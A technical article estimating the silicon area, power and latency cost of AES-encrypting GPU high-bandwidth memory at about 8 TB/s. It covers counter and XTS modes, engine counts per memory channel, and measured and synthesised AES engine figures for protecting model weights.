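# The silicon area, power and latency cost of AES encryption at 8 TB/s of GPU memory bandwidth

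## Encrypting GPU memory with AES

A graphics processing unit (GPU) running an AI model stores it in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. To encrypt that memory, designers would put encryption hardware between the processor's caches and the stacks. The hardware would use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind most web traffic and disk encryption. The stacks would then hold only ciphertext, and data would be unencrypted only on the processor die. Server CPUs already encrypt their main memory this way. It is harder on a GPU because the cipher would have to keep up with HBM, which accelerators from 2024 and 2025 read at about 8 terabytes per second (TB/s). Published estimates of what that would require differ by a factor of several hundred.

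### From the memory stacks to the processor

HBM gets its high bandwidth from a wide data interface. Vertical connections through the silicon link the DRAM dies in a stack, and a very large number of short wires link the stack to the processor. AMD's white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture says the data interface of one stack is 1,024 bits wide in the previous generation and 2,048 bits wide in HBM4. AMD's 2026 MI455X accelerator has twelve HBM4 stacks, for a total interface width of 24,576 bits.

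On the GPU, the wires run to memory controllers, which turn requests for addresses into DRAM commands. On large GPUs the controllers generally sit along the die edges that face the stacks, which keeps the wires short. One controller, with the cache banks and memory channels it serves, makes up a memory partition. Each partition handles its own slice of the addresses, and all of them work in parallel. The partitions are the natural place for the cipher because all HBM traffic passes through them, already split into streams of manageable size. CPU designers chose the same place. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026), a study of confidential computing on GPUs, describes memory encryption engines as part of the memory controller.

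Most of what crosses these wires during AI inference is model weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to run through the model's layers again for each token. The MI455X has 432 GB of HBM but only 192 MB of level-2 cache, so the weights have to stream in from HBM at every step, with one pass serving all the requests that the GPU is handling together. NVIDIA, in its description of the Rubin GPU, calls this phase fundamentally bound by the memory subsystem. An encryption layer that delivered only half the memory's bandwidth would therefore nearly halve the speed at which such a model generates text. Most of the traffic is reads, because a server writes the weights once, when it loads the model, and then reads them repeatedly.

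### The cipher

AES works on 16-byte blocks. It treats each block as a four-by-four grid of bytes and scrambles it in rounds. In each round, the hardware replaces every byte with another from a fixed 256-entry table (the S-box), shifts the rows of the grid, mixes the bytes within each column, and XORs the result with a 16-byte round key. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ; applying it twice with the same string restores the original. The hardware also XORs the block with key material before the first round, and it skips the column mixing in the last round.

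AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Each round substitutes 16 bytes, so one block needs 160 S-box lookups with AES-128 and 224 with AES-256. A design that gives each round its own hardware is therefore roughly 40% larger for AES-256, which may explain why two published engines differ in area.

Hardware designers can build the rounds in two ways. An iterative engine has the circuitry for one round (sometimes a few) and sends each block through it repeatedly. With circuitry for one round, AES-128 takes ten passes, so the engine finishes one block every ten clock cycles. A pipelined engine has ten copies of the round circuitry in a row, with registers between them. Each block still takes ten cycles, but a new one can enter every cycle, so once the pipeline is full, one also leaves every cycle. At 1 GHz, the iterative engine encrypts 1.6 GB/s and the pipelined one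 16 GB/s.

The pipelined engine is about ten times as large, so the two designs have similar throughput per unit of area. The pipeline mostly saves the control logic and bookkeeping that many small engines would need.

### Direct encryption and counter mode

AES encrypts a single 16-byte block. Applying it to a whole memory requires a mode of operation, and the choice of mode determines whether the processor has to wait for the cipher.

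Direct encryption passes the data itself through AES. With K for the key, P for the plain data and C for the ciphertext:

C = AES(K, P)

P = AES⁻¹(K, C)

In this bare form, equal blocks give equal ciphertext wherever they lie, and the pattern of repeats in the data stays visible. XTS, a mode that came from disk encryption, repairs this by mixing in a value that depends on the location, the tweak T. For the AES block at position j within a unit of memory whose address is i, with two keys K₁ and K₂:

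Tⱼ = AES(K₂, i) ⊗ αʲ

Cⱼ = AES(K₁, Pⱼ ⊕ Tⱼ) ⊕ Tⱼ

Pⱼ = AES⁻¹(K₁, Cⱼ ⊕ Tⱼ) ⊕ Tⱼ

Here ⊕ is XOR, and ⊗ αʲ is a multiplication in a finite field, which takes little more than a shift and a few XORs per step in hardware. According to Yang and Jog, Intel's TDX, which isolates confidential virtual machines on Intel servers, uses AES-XTS in the memory controller for every access to a virtual machine's private memory. AES-XTS needs no stored counters, but it adds the cipher's whole delay to each memory read. The controller knows the address, so it can compute the tweak in advance, but AES⁻¹ in the third formula cannot begin until the ciphertext has come back from the DRAM.

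Counter mode never sends the data through AES. It encrypts a number that the controller already knows and uses the output as a keystream:

Sⱼ = AES(K, address ‖ version ‖ j)

Cⱼ = Pⱼ ⊕ Sⱼ

Pⱼ = Cⱼ ⊕ Sⱼ

The sign ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end to fill the 16 input bytes. Yang and Jog write the same thing as OTP = AES(IV, key), where OTP (one-time pad) is the keystream and IV (initialisation vector) is the non-repeating number. Encryption and decryption are the same operation, so the hardware needs only the forward cipher. The keystream does not depend on the data, so the engine can compute it while the DRAM is still fetching the ciphertext. If the keystream is ready when the ciphertext arrives, only one XOR remains.

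The price of this is a strict rule: the same counter must never encrypt two different pieces of data under the same key. Suppose it did, with P and P′ as the two pieces. Both ciphertexts would contain the same keystream S, and XORing them would cancel it:

C ⊕ C′ = (P ⊕ S) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ S) = P ⊕ P′

Anyone with both ciphertexts can compute the XOR of the two plaintexts without the key. Wherever they know or can easily guess one plaintext, they can recover the other, regardless of the strength of AES.

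Including the address in the counter gives each location a different counter. A version number, which must increase with each write, does the same for successive writes to one location. Reads do not need a new version because they reuse the old counter on the old data. One version number can therefore cover all of a model's weights until another model is loaded. Working data that the GPU rewrites constantly is harder to handle because the controller must store a version for each piece. CPU designs that stored version numbers and tamper-detection codes for every cache line had high overhead; Yang and Jog cite Intel's SGX, which set aside 25% of its protected memory for this metadata. XTS needs no version numbers and leaks less when data change than counter mode would with a reused counter. An observer can tell when the same value is written to the same address twice, because the ciphertext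 is identical, but combining the ciphertexts of two different values does not cancel the encryption.

NVIDIA's current GPUs already have to avoid reusing counters on their external links, where they use AES-GCM, a form of counter mode that adds a tag for detecting changes. Its usual counter consists of a 96-bit initialisation vector and a 32-bit block number. In its release notes for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) warns that transfers on the H100 fail once initialisation vectors run out, which is better than reusing them.

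### A 64-byte memory block in the engines

A 64-byte memory block holds four AES blocks. To encrypt it in counter mode, the controller forms four inputs with the same address and version, and with j running from 0 to 3. The engine turns them into four 16-byte pieces of keystream, which the controller XORs with the data. XTS also needs four AES operations for the data, plus a fifth for the tweak if every 64-byte block gets its own.

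How long this takes depends on the hardware. The table assumes AES-128 and one round per clock cycle, and ignores the XORs.

| Arrangement | Copies of the round circuitry | Cycles until all 64 bytes are ready | Sustained bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One iterative engine | 1 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Four iterative engines | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| One pipelined engine | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Four pipelined engines | 40 | 10 | 64 |

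The single pipelined engine needs 13 cycles because the four inputs enter one after another and the last one starts three cycles late. Four iterative engines finish in ten cycles with less than half the circuitry, but they can't accept new inputs during that time, so under a steady stream of reads their throughput is 40% of the pipelined engine's. Four pipelined engines are ten times the size of four iterative ones and finish a lone memory block no sooner. The extra hardware is useful only when requests keep coming, as they do when a GPU is streaming weights.

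Increasing an AES engine's throughput can also increase its latency. Splitting each round into two shorter pipeline stages allows a higher clock speed, so the engine can process more bytes per second. But each block then passes through twenty stages, and the extra registers between them usually make its total latency slightly longer.

Energy per bit is the figure to use when comparing the power of AES engines. A hypothetical small engine that draws 1 milliwatt and encrypts 1 gigabit per second uses 1 picojoule (pJ) per bit. A large engine that draws 30 milliwatts at 128 gigabits per second uses only 0.23 pJ per bit, so at a fixed memory bandwidth it needs about a quarter of the power. A smart card designer would still pick the small engine, and many published AES engines were designed with similar goals. Their headline numbers are therefore of little use for a GPU until they are converted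 to area and energy at a given throughput.

### Why HBM is in the clear today

Encrypting GPU memory helps protect a model when someone else controls the machine. A company that has spent heavily on training a model often runs it in data centres that belong to others, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant and someone with physical access as parties who could read the weights on an unprotected system. The industry's answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a workload from the machine's operator and gives the customer a signed report proving which software is running.

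NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes 256-bit AES-GCM engines on the paths into and out of the GPU. Inside the package, the compute engines work on unencrypted data in HBM. Firewalls keep the host out of the GPU's memory, and the firmware wipes that memory before a new user gets the device. Nertney's reason for leaving HBM unencrypted is that HBM inside the package is considered "secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers", which are devices that sit on a connection and record what passes. He gives this reason under memory bandwidth, in a list of things that confidential mode does not slow down. He gives no figures for the silicon area, power or latency that encrypting HBM would have added.

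*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) no longer includes that sentence, but the performance section around it is also gone, so the omission is weak evidence of a change of mind. The paper still places "sophisticated physical attacks" outside what the product defends against. Independent researchers mostly accept this boundary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, exclude physical probing of HBM from their threat model because dense, multi-layer packaging makes it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Yang and Jog adopt the same premise and trace it to Graviton, a 2018 GPU security design. This argument is weaker against a well-funded state that can afford to ruin several cards than against a thief with one stolen card, and the state is the adversary that would justify encrypting HBM.

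NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose DRAM sits outside the GPU package, supports the company's account of its reasons. According to the 2025 release notes, traffic between this card's GPU and memory is encrypted. The entry for the B200, which has HBM, doesn't mention such encryption. NVIDIA evidently can build memory encryption into a GPU of this generation and does so where the wires are easier to reach, although the card's bandwidth is far below the B200's.

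Nertney's explicit statement is a better guide, at least for the H100, than a recent description by Asad and Grunseid, who write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Their list of encrypted boundaries covers copies over PCIe (the link to the CPU), the command channel and NVLink traffic between GPUs, but not HBM, and they state that they did not audit security.

There is less evidence about the accelerators of 2026. NVIDIA promises that Rubin's confidential computing will secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use", but does not say whether the HBM holds ciphertext. AMD gives the MI455X a trusted execution environment and an optional AES-256-GCM unit on the links between GPUs. Those links carry up to 3.6 TB/s, so a unit that kept up with them would handle about a sixth of the chip's HBM bandwidth. AMD does not mention encryption when it describes the memory system.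 Neither company documents encrypted HBM, but this does not show that no 2026 accelerator has it, since Google, Amazon, Huawei and others also build accelerators.

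## How many AES engines 8 TB/s requires

A pipelined engine finishes one 16-byte block per clock cycle, so its throughput is 16 bytes multiplied by its clock frequency. Dividing the memory bandwidth by that throughput gives the number of engines. With B for the bandwidth in bytes per second, f for the clock frequency in hertz and N for the number of engines:

N = ⌈B / (16 × f)⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up, because a chip can't contain a fraction of an engine. At 8 TB/s, the memory delivers 500 billion AES blocks per second. An engine running at 1 GHz encrypts one billion blocks per second, so the GPU needs 500 engines.

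The table applies the rule to 8 TB/s at five clock frequencies. For comparison, the last two columns give the counts for iterative engines with circuitry for one round.

| Clock | Throughput of one pipelined engine | Pipelined engines, any key length | Iterative engines, AES-128 | Iterative engines, AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 MHz | 13.6 GB/s | 589 | 5,883 | 8,236 |
| 1 GHz | 16 GB/s | 500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
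| 1.5 GHz | 24 GB/s | 334 | 3,334 | 4,667 |
| 2 GHz | 32 GB/s | 250 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| 2.4 GHz | 38.4 GB/s | 209 | 2,084 | 2,917 |

Key length changes the number of engines needed only if they are iterative. AES-256 has four more rounds than AES-128. In a pipelined engine, these become four more stages, so each block takes four cycles longer, but the engine still finishes one block every cycle. An iterative engine runs every round on the same circuit, so each block occupies it for four more cycles. At 1 GHz, its throughput falls from 1.6 to 1.14 GB/s, and the GPU needs 7,000 engines instead of 5,000.

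The 500 pipelined engines contain as many copies of the round circuit as the iterative engines do, 5,000 for AES-128 and 7,000 for AES-256. An engine count is therefore a poor guide to die area unless the engine design is also described.

The 8 TB/s covers reads and writes together, because HBM uses the same data wires for both in turn. In counter mode, the same engines can handle both reads and writes, so the count doesn't need to double. With direct encryption, either each engine needs circuitry for both the forward and the inverse cipher, or the GPU needs extra engines for writes.

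XTS also needs engines to encrypt its tweaks. At 1 GHz, a separate tweak for every 64-byte memory block raises the count from 500 engines to 625, and one for every 32 bytes raises it to 750. Designers can avoid most of this increase by encrypting one tweak for a larger unit, such as 4 KB. The counts that follow assume counter mode.

### Matching engines to memory channels

HBM supplies data in many narrow streams, whereas the sizing rule assumes a single stream that any engine can work on. The HBM3 standard, published in 2022 by the memory-chip standards body JEDEC, specifies 16 independent channels per stack, each with two pseudo-channels. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two pseudo-channels share command wires but have separate data wires, and can transfer data at the same time. A stack with 1,024 data wires thus has 32 pseudo-channels of 32 wires each.

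HBM3 runs at up to 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per wire, or 819 GB/s per stack. HBM3E is a faster version with the same number of data wires. NVIDIA lists eight HBM3E stacks and 8 TB/s for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its B300 products, and AMD gives the same figures for the MI355X. (A correction note under NVIDIA's article mentions twelve stacks, but the stated interface width of 8,192 bits matches eight, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists eight for both the B200 and the B300.) Eight stacks have 256 pseudo-channels, so each pseudo-channel carries 31.25 GB/s. A single pipelined engine running at 1.95 GHz can keep up with that.

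The 8 TB/s is a slightly rounded figure. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, the MI355X runs its memory at 8 Gb/s per wire, which makes 32 GB/s per pseudo-channel and calls for an engine clock of exactly 2 GHz. In general, 32 wires at r Gb/s carry 4r GB/s, and an engine at f GHz encrypts 16f GB/s, so one engine per pseudo-channel is enough when:

f ≥ r / 4

One AES engine also keeps pace with a pseudo-channel during a single access. GPUs read HBM in 32-byte pieces, and at 8 Gb/s per wire each piece occupies a pseudo-channel for one nanosecond. Each piece contains two AES blocks, which occupy an engine for two cycles, or one nanosecond at 2 GHz.

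At any clock below 1.95 GHz, each pseudo-channel needs a second engine. At 1.5 GHz the GPU would have 512 engines instead of the 334 that the rule gives, with about 35% of their capacity unused. Less capacity is wasted if larger groups of pseudo-channels share engines. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a study of HBM2 chips, notes that a system could have one controller per channel or one per pseudo-channel. NVIDIA describes Blackwell Ultra as having 16 controllers, each 512 bits wide and therefore responsible for half a stack. The next table shows how many engines 8 TB/s requires if engines can share work only within a group of one of these sizes.

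| Clock | Whole GPU as one group | 16 controllers, 500 GB/s each | 128 channels, 62.5 GB/s each | 256 pseudo-channels, 31.25 GB/s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 MHz | 589 | 592 | 640 | 768 |
| 1 GHz | 500 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 1.5 GHz | 334 | 336 | 384 | 512 |
| 2 GHz | 250 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 2.4 GHz | 209 | 224 | 256 | 256 |

Grouping engines by pseudo-channel barely changes the number required at 1 GHz or 2 GHz, because a whole number of engines almost exactly matches a pseudo-channel's bandwidth. At 1.5 GHz, grouping raises the number by more than half. 2 GHz is a convenient target for HBM3E because it requires 256 engines, one for each pseudo-channel, with almost no spare throughput. A designer who can't reach that clock with one pipeline stage per round can split the rounds into shorter stages.

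### Why spare capacity stays where it is

The address of a piece of data determines which pseudo-channel holds it, so the data always arrives at the same place on the edge of the die. An engine elsewhere could help only if extra hardware carried the counter to it and the keystream back. Each engine shared this way would need 128 wires running at the engine's clock speed for the keystream alone, plus buffers and logic to match the keystream with the right data. Sharing may be worthwhile within one controller, where the distances are short. Across the die, the extra wires would compete for space with the GPU's connections between caches and compute units.

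Sharing engines across the whole GPU would also help little during text generation. Engines have spare capacity only when their channels are partly idle, and language models keep the channels about equally busy. Nam and colleagues simulated three models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 1 and Llama 3) and found an almost perfectly even load across the channels of conventional HBM4. The models read their data in large pieces, which the GPU spreads over all channels. All but one of Grok 1's weight matrices are larger than 12 MB. Reading 12 MB takes 375,000 accesses of 32 bytes, or about 1,460 for each of 256 pseudo-channels.

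The load is spread less evenly across channels when the GPU places larger consecutive pieces of data in each one. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) reports that large pieces concentrate accesses in fewer channels and reduce the effective bandwidth. Nam and colleagues also saw some imbalance when they raised the access size from 32 bytes to 4 KB, especially in DeepSeek-V3's feed-forward layers at small batch sizes.

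When traffic is uneven, engines that match their channel's full speed don't slow it further, since the channel's own wires are already the limit. But if each engine could handle only 80% of its channel's bandwidth, a busy channel would run at 80% of its speed while the engines on quieter channels were idle. Each group of engines therefore has to match the peak bandwidth of its own channels, not just the average over the GPU. The engines can be slightly slower than that peak, though, because the data wires carry nothing while DRAM refreshes its cells or switches between reading and writing.

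### A simulation with half the engines

One experiment appears to show that a GPU can work with far fewer engines. Yuan, Yudha and colleagues simulated a GPU based on NVIDIA's Volta architecture, with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth divided among 32 partitions, in *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021). Earlier work by Zuo and colleagues had identified low AES engine throughput as the main obstacle to encrypting GPU memory, and Yuan and colleagues used pipelined engines to remove it. Each engine ran at the 850 MHz memory clock and delivered 13.6 GB/s. Two engines matched a partition's bandwidth of about 27.1 GB/s, so the GPU had 64 engines in all, the same number the sizing rule gives for 868 GB/s.

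They then removed one engine from each partition. The remaining 32 could encrypt data at only half the memory's peak bandwidth, but most of the 14 benchmark programs ran about as fast as before. b+tree and kmeans ran a little slower. Five memory-intensive programs ran slightly faster, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to changes in how the GPU ordered its work and cache accesses. They concluded that one pipelined engine per partition is a reasonable solution to the throughput problem.

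That conclusion depends on the rest of the design. Besides encrypting data, the simulated GPU kept a counter and a tamper-detecting authentication code for every 128-byte cache line, and it protected the counters with a tree of hashes. It stored all of this in its memory, with only small caches on the chip, so it had to fetch it over the same wires as the data. In the first version of the design, counters and authentication codes made up nearly half of all memory requests. The complete scheme slowed the programs by about 63% on average with all 64 engines. Eliminating the cryptographic delay did not help, but ideal caches for the counters, codes and hashes restored nearly all of the lost speed.

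A rough calculation shows why half the engines were enough under these conditions. The most demanding benchmarks used about 80% of the memory bandwidth without protection. If such a program slows by 63%, it moves its own data at 37% of the original rate, or about 30% of the peak bandwidth. Only this data passes through the cipher, and one engine per partition can handle 50% of the peak. Programs that used less than half of the bandwidth without protection would not have needed the second engine in any design.

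A GPU that encrypts model weights can avoid most of the additional traffic, because it needs only one version number for all the weights, or none with XTS. If the design also stores no authentication codes in memory, the full bandwidth is available for data and the AES engines become the limit. The benchmark fdtd2d used 82–83% of the bandwidth on the unprotected GPU. If the engines could handle only half the bandwidth and there were no other bottleneck, fdtd2d would lose roughly 39% of its speed. Yuan and colleagues write that the shortage of AES throughput may appear "only after the memory bottleneck is addressed".

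None of the 14 benchmarks was a language model. Language models would slow down more than fdtd2d because memory bandwidth limits their speed. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how, for each new token, the GPU reads the weights and the whole KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier text. An 8 TB/s accelerator serving such a model therefore needs all 500 engines at 1 GHz.

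### The accelerators of 2026

Memory bandwidth has grown quickly since the H100, and the number of AES engines required grows in proportion. The table applies the rule to recent accelerators, treating each GPU's engines as one group.

| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Engines at 1 GHz | Engines at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | HBM3 | 3.35 TB/s | 210 | 105 |
| NVIDIA H200 | HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 300 | 150 |
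| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | HBM3E, 8 stacks | 8 TB/s | 500 | 250 |
| AMD MI355X | HBM3E, 8 stacks | 8 TB/s | 500 | 250 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4, 8 stacks | 19.2 TB/s | 1,200 | 600 |
| AMD MI455X | HBM4, 12 stacks | 23.3 TB/s | 1,457 | 729 |

In July 2026 NVIDIA still listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s, which would take 688 engines at 2 GHz. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has since lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s in its product pages and datasheet without announcing the change. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) reports a matching cut for the module with two Rubin GPUs, from 44 to 38.5 TB/s, and a deeper one for the eight-GPU NVL8 system, from 176 to 130 TB/s. That leaves each GPU in the NVL8 with 16.25 TB/s, which would take 508 engines at 2 GHz.

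HBM4 reaches these speeds mainly through more channels. JEDEC doubled the number of channels to 32 per stack, or 64 pseudo-channels, each still with 32 data wires. The condition f ≥ r / 4 therefore also applies to HBM4, and whether one engine per pseudo-channel is enough depends on the speed of each wire.

AMD and NVIDIA run their memory at different speeds per wire, which changes the clock speed each AES engine needs. ServeTheHome puts the MI455X at roughly 7.6 Gb/s per wire, slightly slower than the MI355X, because AMD gets its bandwidth from twelve stacks. With one engine per pseudo-channel, the GPU would have 768 engines, and each would need to run at only 1.9 GHz. NVIDIA's Rubin uses eight stacks and runs them faster. Its 19.2 TB/s works out at about 9.4 Gb/s per wire, so a single engine per pseudo-channel would have to run at 2.34 GHz. If the engines could reach only 2 GHz, each of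 Rubin's 512 pseudo-channels would need two. Rubin would then have 1,024 engines, a third more than the MI455X, despite having 18% less bandwidth.

If the two pseudo-channels of each channel shared three engines, Rubin's engine count would fall to 768, and sharing across a whole controller would bring it close to the 600 given by the sizing rule. Sharing will become more valuable if wire speeds keep rising. ServeTheHome lists a maximum of 13 Gb/s per wire for HBM4, and at that speed a single engine per pseudo-channel would have to run at 3.25 GHz.

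## What AES engines cost in CPUs and on test chips

The silicon area and power of several hundred AES engines depend on the design of each engine. Published engines range from about 2,000 to about 100,000 logic gates, with throughput from under 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) to over 300 Gb/s. They can be compared by throughput per unit of silicon area, in Gb/s per mm², and by energy per bit. The target of 8 TB/s is 64,000 Gb/s.

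The figures also differ in reliability. Measurements on a finished chip are the most reliable because they include its real wiring, clock network and leakage current. Synthesis figures come from earlier in the design process, when a program translates the design into gates from a manufacturer's library and adds up their area, delay and power, but only estimates the wiring. Projections are the least reliable because they multiply a typical gate count by a typical gate size.

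### One engine for each memory channel of a CPU

The AES engine closest to what a GPU would need comes from a CPU study, *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017). Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues wanted to replace the weak data scrambling in Intel's memory controllers with encryption. They started from an open-source AES design that spends two clock cycles on each round and runs at 2.5 GHz when built at 45 nm. Fitting each round into one cycle lowered the clock to 2.4 GHz but roughly halved the time to produce 16 bytes of keystream.

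The resulting pipelined engine has a throughput of 39 GB/s (38.4 at exactly 16 bytes per cycle). It produces the keystream for a 64-byte memory block in 13 cycles, or 5.4 nanoseconds (ns), with AES-128 and in 17 cycles, or 7.08 ns, with AES-256. It looks up the results of each round's steps in tables, which is fast but usually takes more area than computing them with logic.

Yitbarek and colleagues synthesised the AES-128 engine for a 45 nm process and compared it with four Intel CPUs that they list as 45 nm parts: an Atom N280, a Core i3-330M, a Core i5-700 and a Xeon W3520. They assumed one engine per memory channel, so they multiplied the engine's area and power by each CPU's number of channels, then divided by the die size and power on Intel's product sheets. They expected the resulting percentages to hold for later processes, since engines and CPUs would shrink together.

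The engines added about 1% or less to the die area, and the share was highest on the small Atom. At full memory traffic, they added up to 17% to the Atom's power and less than 3% to that of the other three CPUs. At 20% of full traffic, the Atom's power overhead fell below 6%. Yitbarek and colleagues considered 20% a cautious assumption for CPUs, because even media streaming used no more than 15% of the available bandwidth. A GPU generating text keeps its memory close to fully busy, so the full-traffic figures are the relevant ones.

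These percentages don't carry over to a GPU, because the Xeon has three memory channels and would need three engines, whereas 8 TB/s takes 209 engines at the same clock. The power and area of a single engine are more useful, and the Atom figures allow a rough estimate of both. Intel lists the Atom N280 at 2.5 W with a 26 mm² die. If the chip has one engine, that engine would use 0.43 W (17% of the power) and 0.26 mm² (1% of the area). The power estimate is consistent with the figure for the Core i3-330M, which has two memory channels and a 35 W rating. Two such engines would add 2.4% to its power, and the reported increase is "below 3%". The AES engine may use less than 0.43 W, because the 17% may be for ChaCha8, the other cipher in the comparison.

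The energy per bit depends on how busy the engine was. The study's performance simulations used DDR4-2400 memory, which delivers 19.2 GB/s per channel, half of what the engine can encrypt. At that rate, 0.43 W is 2.8 pJ per bit. If the 0.43 W is instead for an engine running at full capacity, the result is 1.4 pJ per bit.

The two Atom percentages also show how much of the power depends on traffic. Let s be the constant part and d the part that grows with traffic, both as percentages of the Atom's power:

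s + d = 17

s + 0.2d < 6

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.8d > 11, so d is more than 13.75. Encrypting data therefore accounts for at least four fifths of the engine's power at full load, and an idle engine uses little power.

### A measured chip from the same process generation

Intel researchers built and measured a 45 nm AES engine (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011, *53 Gbps native GF(2⁴)² composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator for content-protection in 45 nm*). It reached 53 Gb/s for AES-128, 44 Gb/s for AES-192 and 38 Gb/s for AES-256, at 1.1 volts and 125 milliwatts (mW). The layout has circuitry for two AES rounds and occupies 0.052 mm².

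The engine must be iterative, because its speeds with the three key lengths are almost exactly inversely proportional to their 10, 12 and 14 rounds. A pipelined engine would run equally fast with all three. At 53 Gb/s, the engine encrypts 414 million blocks per second. Each block needs ten rounds, shared between two round circuits, so each circuit completes about 2.1 billion rounds per second.

Much of the engine's density comes from its S-boxes. The hard part of an S-box is finding the inverse of a byte in a finite field with 256 elements. Mathew and colleagues split each byte into two 4-bit halves, so that much smaller circuits can do the arithmetic, and kept the data in this form through all the rounds. Their S-box is 25% smaller, at 759 µm², and has 37% less delay. The 32 S-boxes needed for two rounds take up nearly half of the layout.

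For AES-128, this chip achieves about 1,020 Gb/s per mm² and uses 2.4 pJ per bit. For AES-256, the figures are about 730 Gb/s per mm² and 3.3 pJ.

Five copies of the layout would contain ten round circuits, as many as a pipelined AES-128 engine. They would occupy 0.26 mm², encrypt at 265 Gb/s and draw 625 mW. The estimate from the Atom was 0.26 mm², 307 Gb/s and up to 430 mW. The areas match partly by luck, since one engine uses lookup tables and the other computes its S-boxes and can also decrypt. Still, the synthesised and measured engines, which are from the same process generation, agree to within about 50% on every figure, so the synthesis results are probably roughly accurate.

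The chip's most quoted efficiency figure is the peak of 2.2 terabits per second per watt reported by Mathew and colleagues. This equals 0.45 pJ per bit, less than a fifth of the energy per bit at full speed, but the engine reaches it only at a much lower voltage. At 0.32 volts, for example, it uses 0.51 pJ per bit but encrypts only 0.8 Gb/s, so a designer would need 66 times as many engines for the same throughput. Combining the peak efficiency with the full-speed throughput of 53 Gb/s would understate the power by a factor of five.

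The energy for switching a circuit grows with the square of the voltage. By that rule alone, lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.32 volts should have cut the energy to 0.2 pJ per bit. The measured figure is higher, most likely because transistors leak current all the time, and a slow engine leaks for longer while it works on each bit.

### Why small engines are poor value

Many published AES engines are much smaller and slower than these. The smallest and slowest are serial engines, which process about one byte at a time with one or a few S-boxes.

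*SecureLoop* (Lee et al., 2023) presents a tool for designing AI accelerators with encrypted memory and compares three types of AES engine. Its "parallel" engine is iterative: it processes all 16 bytes of a block at once and reuses the same circuitry for each round. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's figures.

| Engine | Cycles per block | Gates | Energy per block | Gates for one block per cycle | Energy per bit |
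|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165.1 pJ | 78,800 | 1.3 pJ |
| Parallel (iterative) | 11 | 9,200 | 194.6 pJ | 101,200 | 1.5 pJ |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 1,008,000 | 6.0 pJ |

The serial engine is by far the smallest, but matching the throughput of one pipelined engine would take 336 serial engines, with nearly 13 times as many gates in total. Matching it with iterative engines would take 28% more gates.

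Serial engines do badly because much of an AES engine doesn't shrink with the number of S-boxes. Any AES-128 engine must store a 128-bit block and normally a 128-bit key. That takes 256 one-bit storage cells, each about as large as five or six simple gates, so storage accounts for roughly 1,400 of the serial engine's 3,000 gates. The engine also needs control logic to steer each byte to the right place. A single S-box needs at least 160 cycles for the block's 160 lookups, and most of the other circuitry is idle while it works. The storage cells use energy for much of that time, which helps explain why the serial engine spends more than four times as much energy per bit as the pipelined one.

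In a simulated accelerator, Lee and colleagues found that 30 serial engines performed about as well as one iterative engine, with ten times the area overhead. (These engines also had circuitry for detecting changes to the data.)

Intel's chips show the same pattern. *A 4900-μm² 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS* (Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, 2020) describes an engine less than a tenth the size of the 2011 layout. Its throughput is 0.839 Gb/s, or 171 Gb/s per mm². Matching one pipelined engine at 1 GHz would take 153 copies and 0.75 mm². The 45 nm design would need 0.13 mm², despite being several process generations older. Part of the difference comes from protecting the 14 nm engine against attackers who measure its power consumption.

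Small engines also use more energy per bit. Intel's NanoAES, which Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues (2015) describe in *340 mV-1.1 V, 289 Gbps/W, 2090-Gate NanoAES Hardware Accelerator*, has a single 8-bit S-box and 2,090 gates. The efficiency in the paper's title, 289 Gb/s per watt, equals 3.5 pJ per bit. The larger engine of 2011 needed 0.45 pJ per bit at its most efficient voltage, even though Intel made it on an older 45 nm process and NanoAES at 22 nm.

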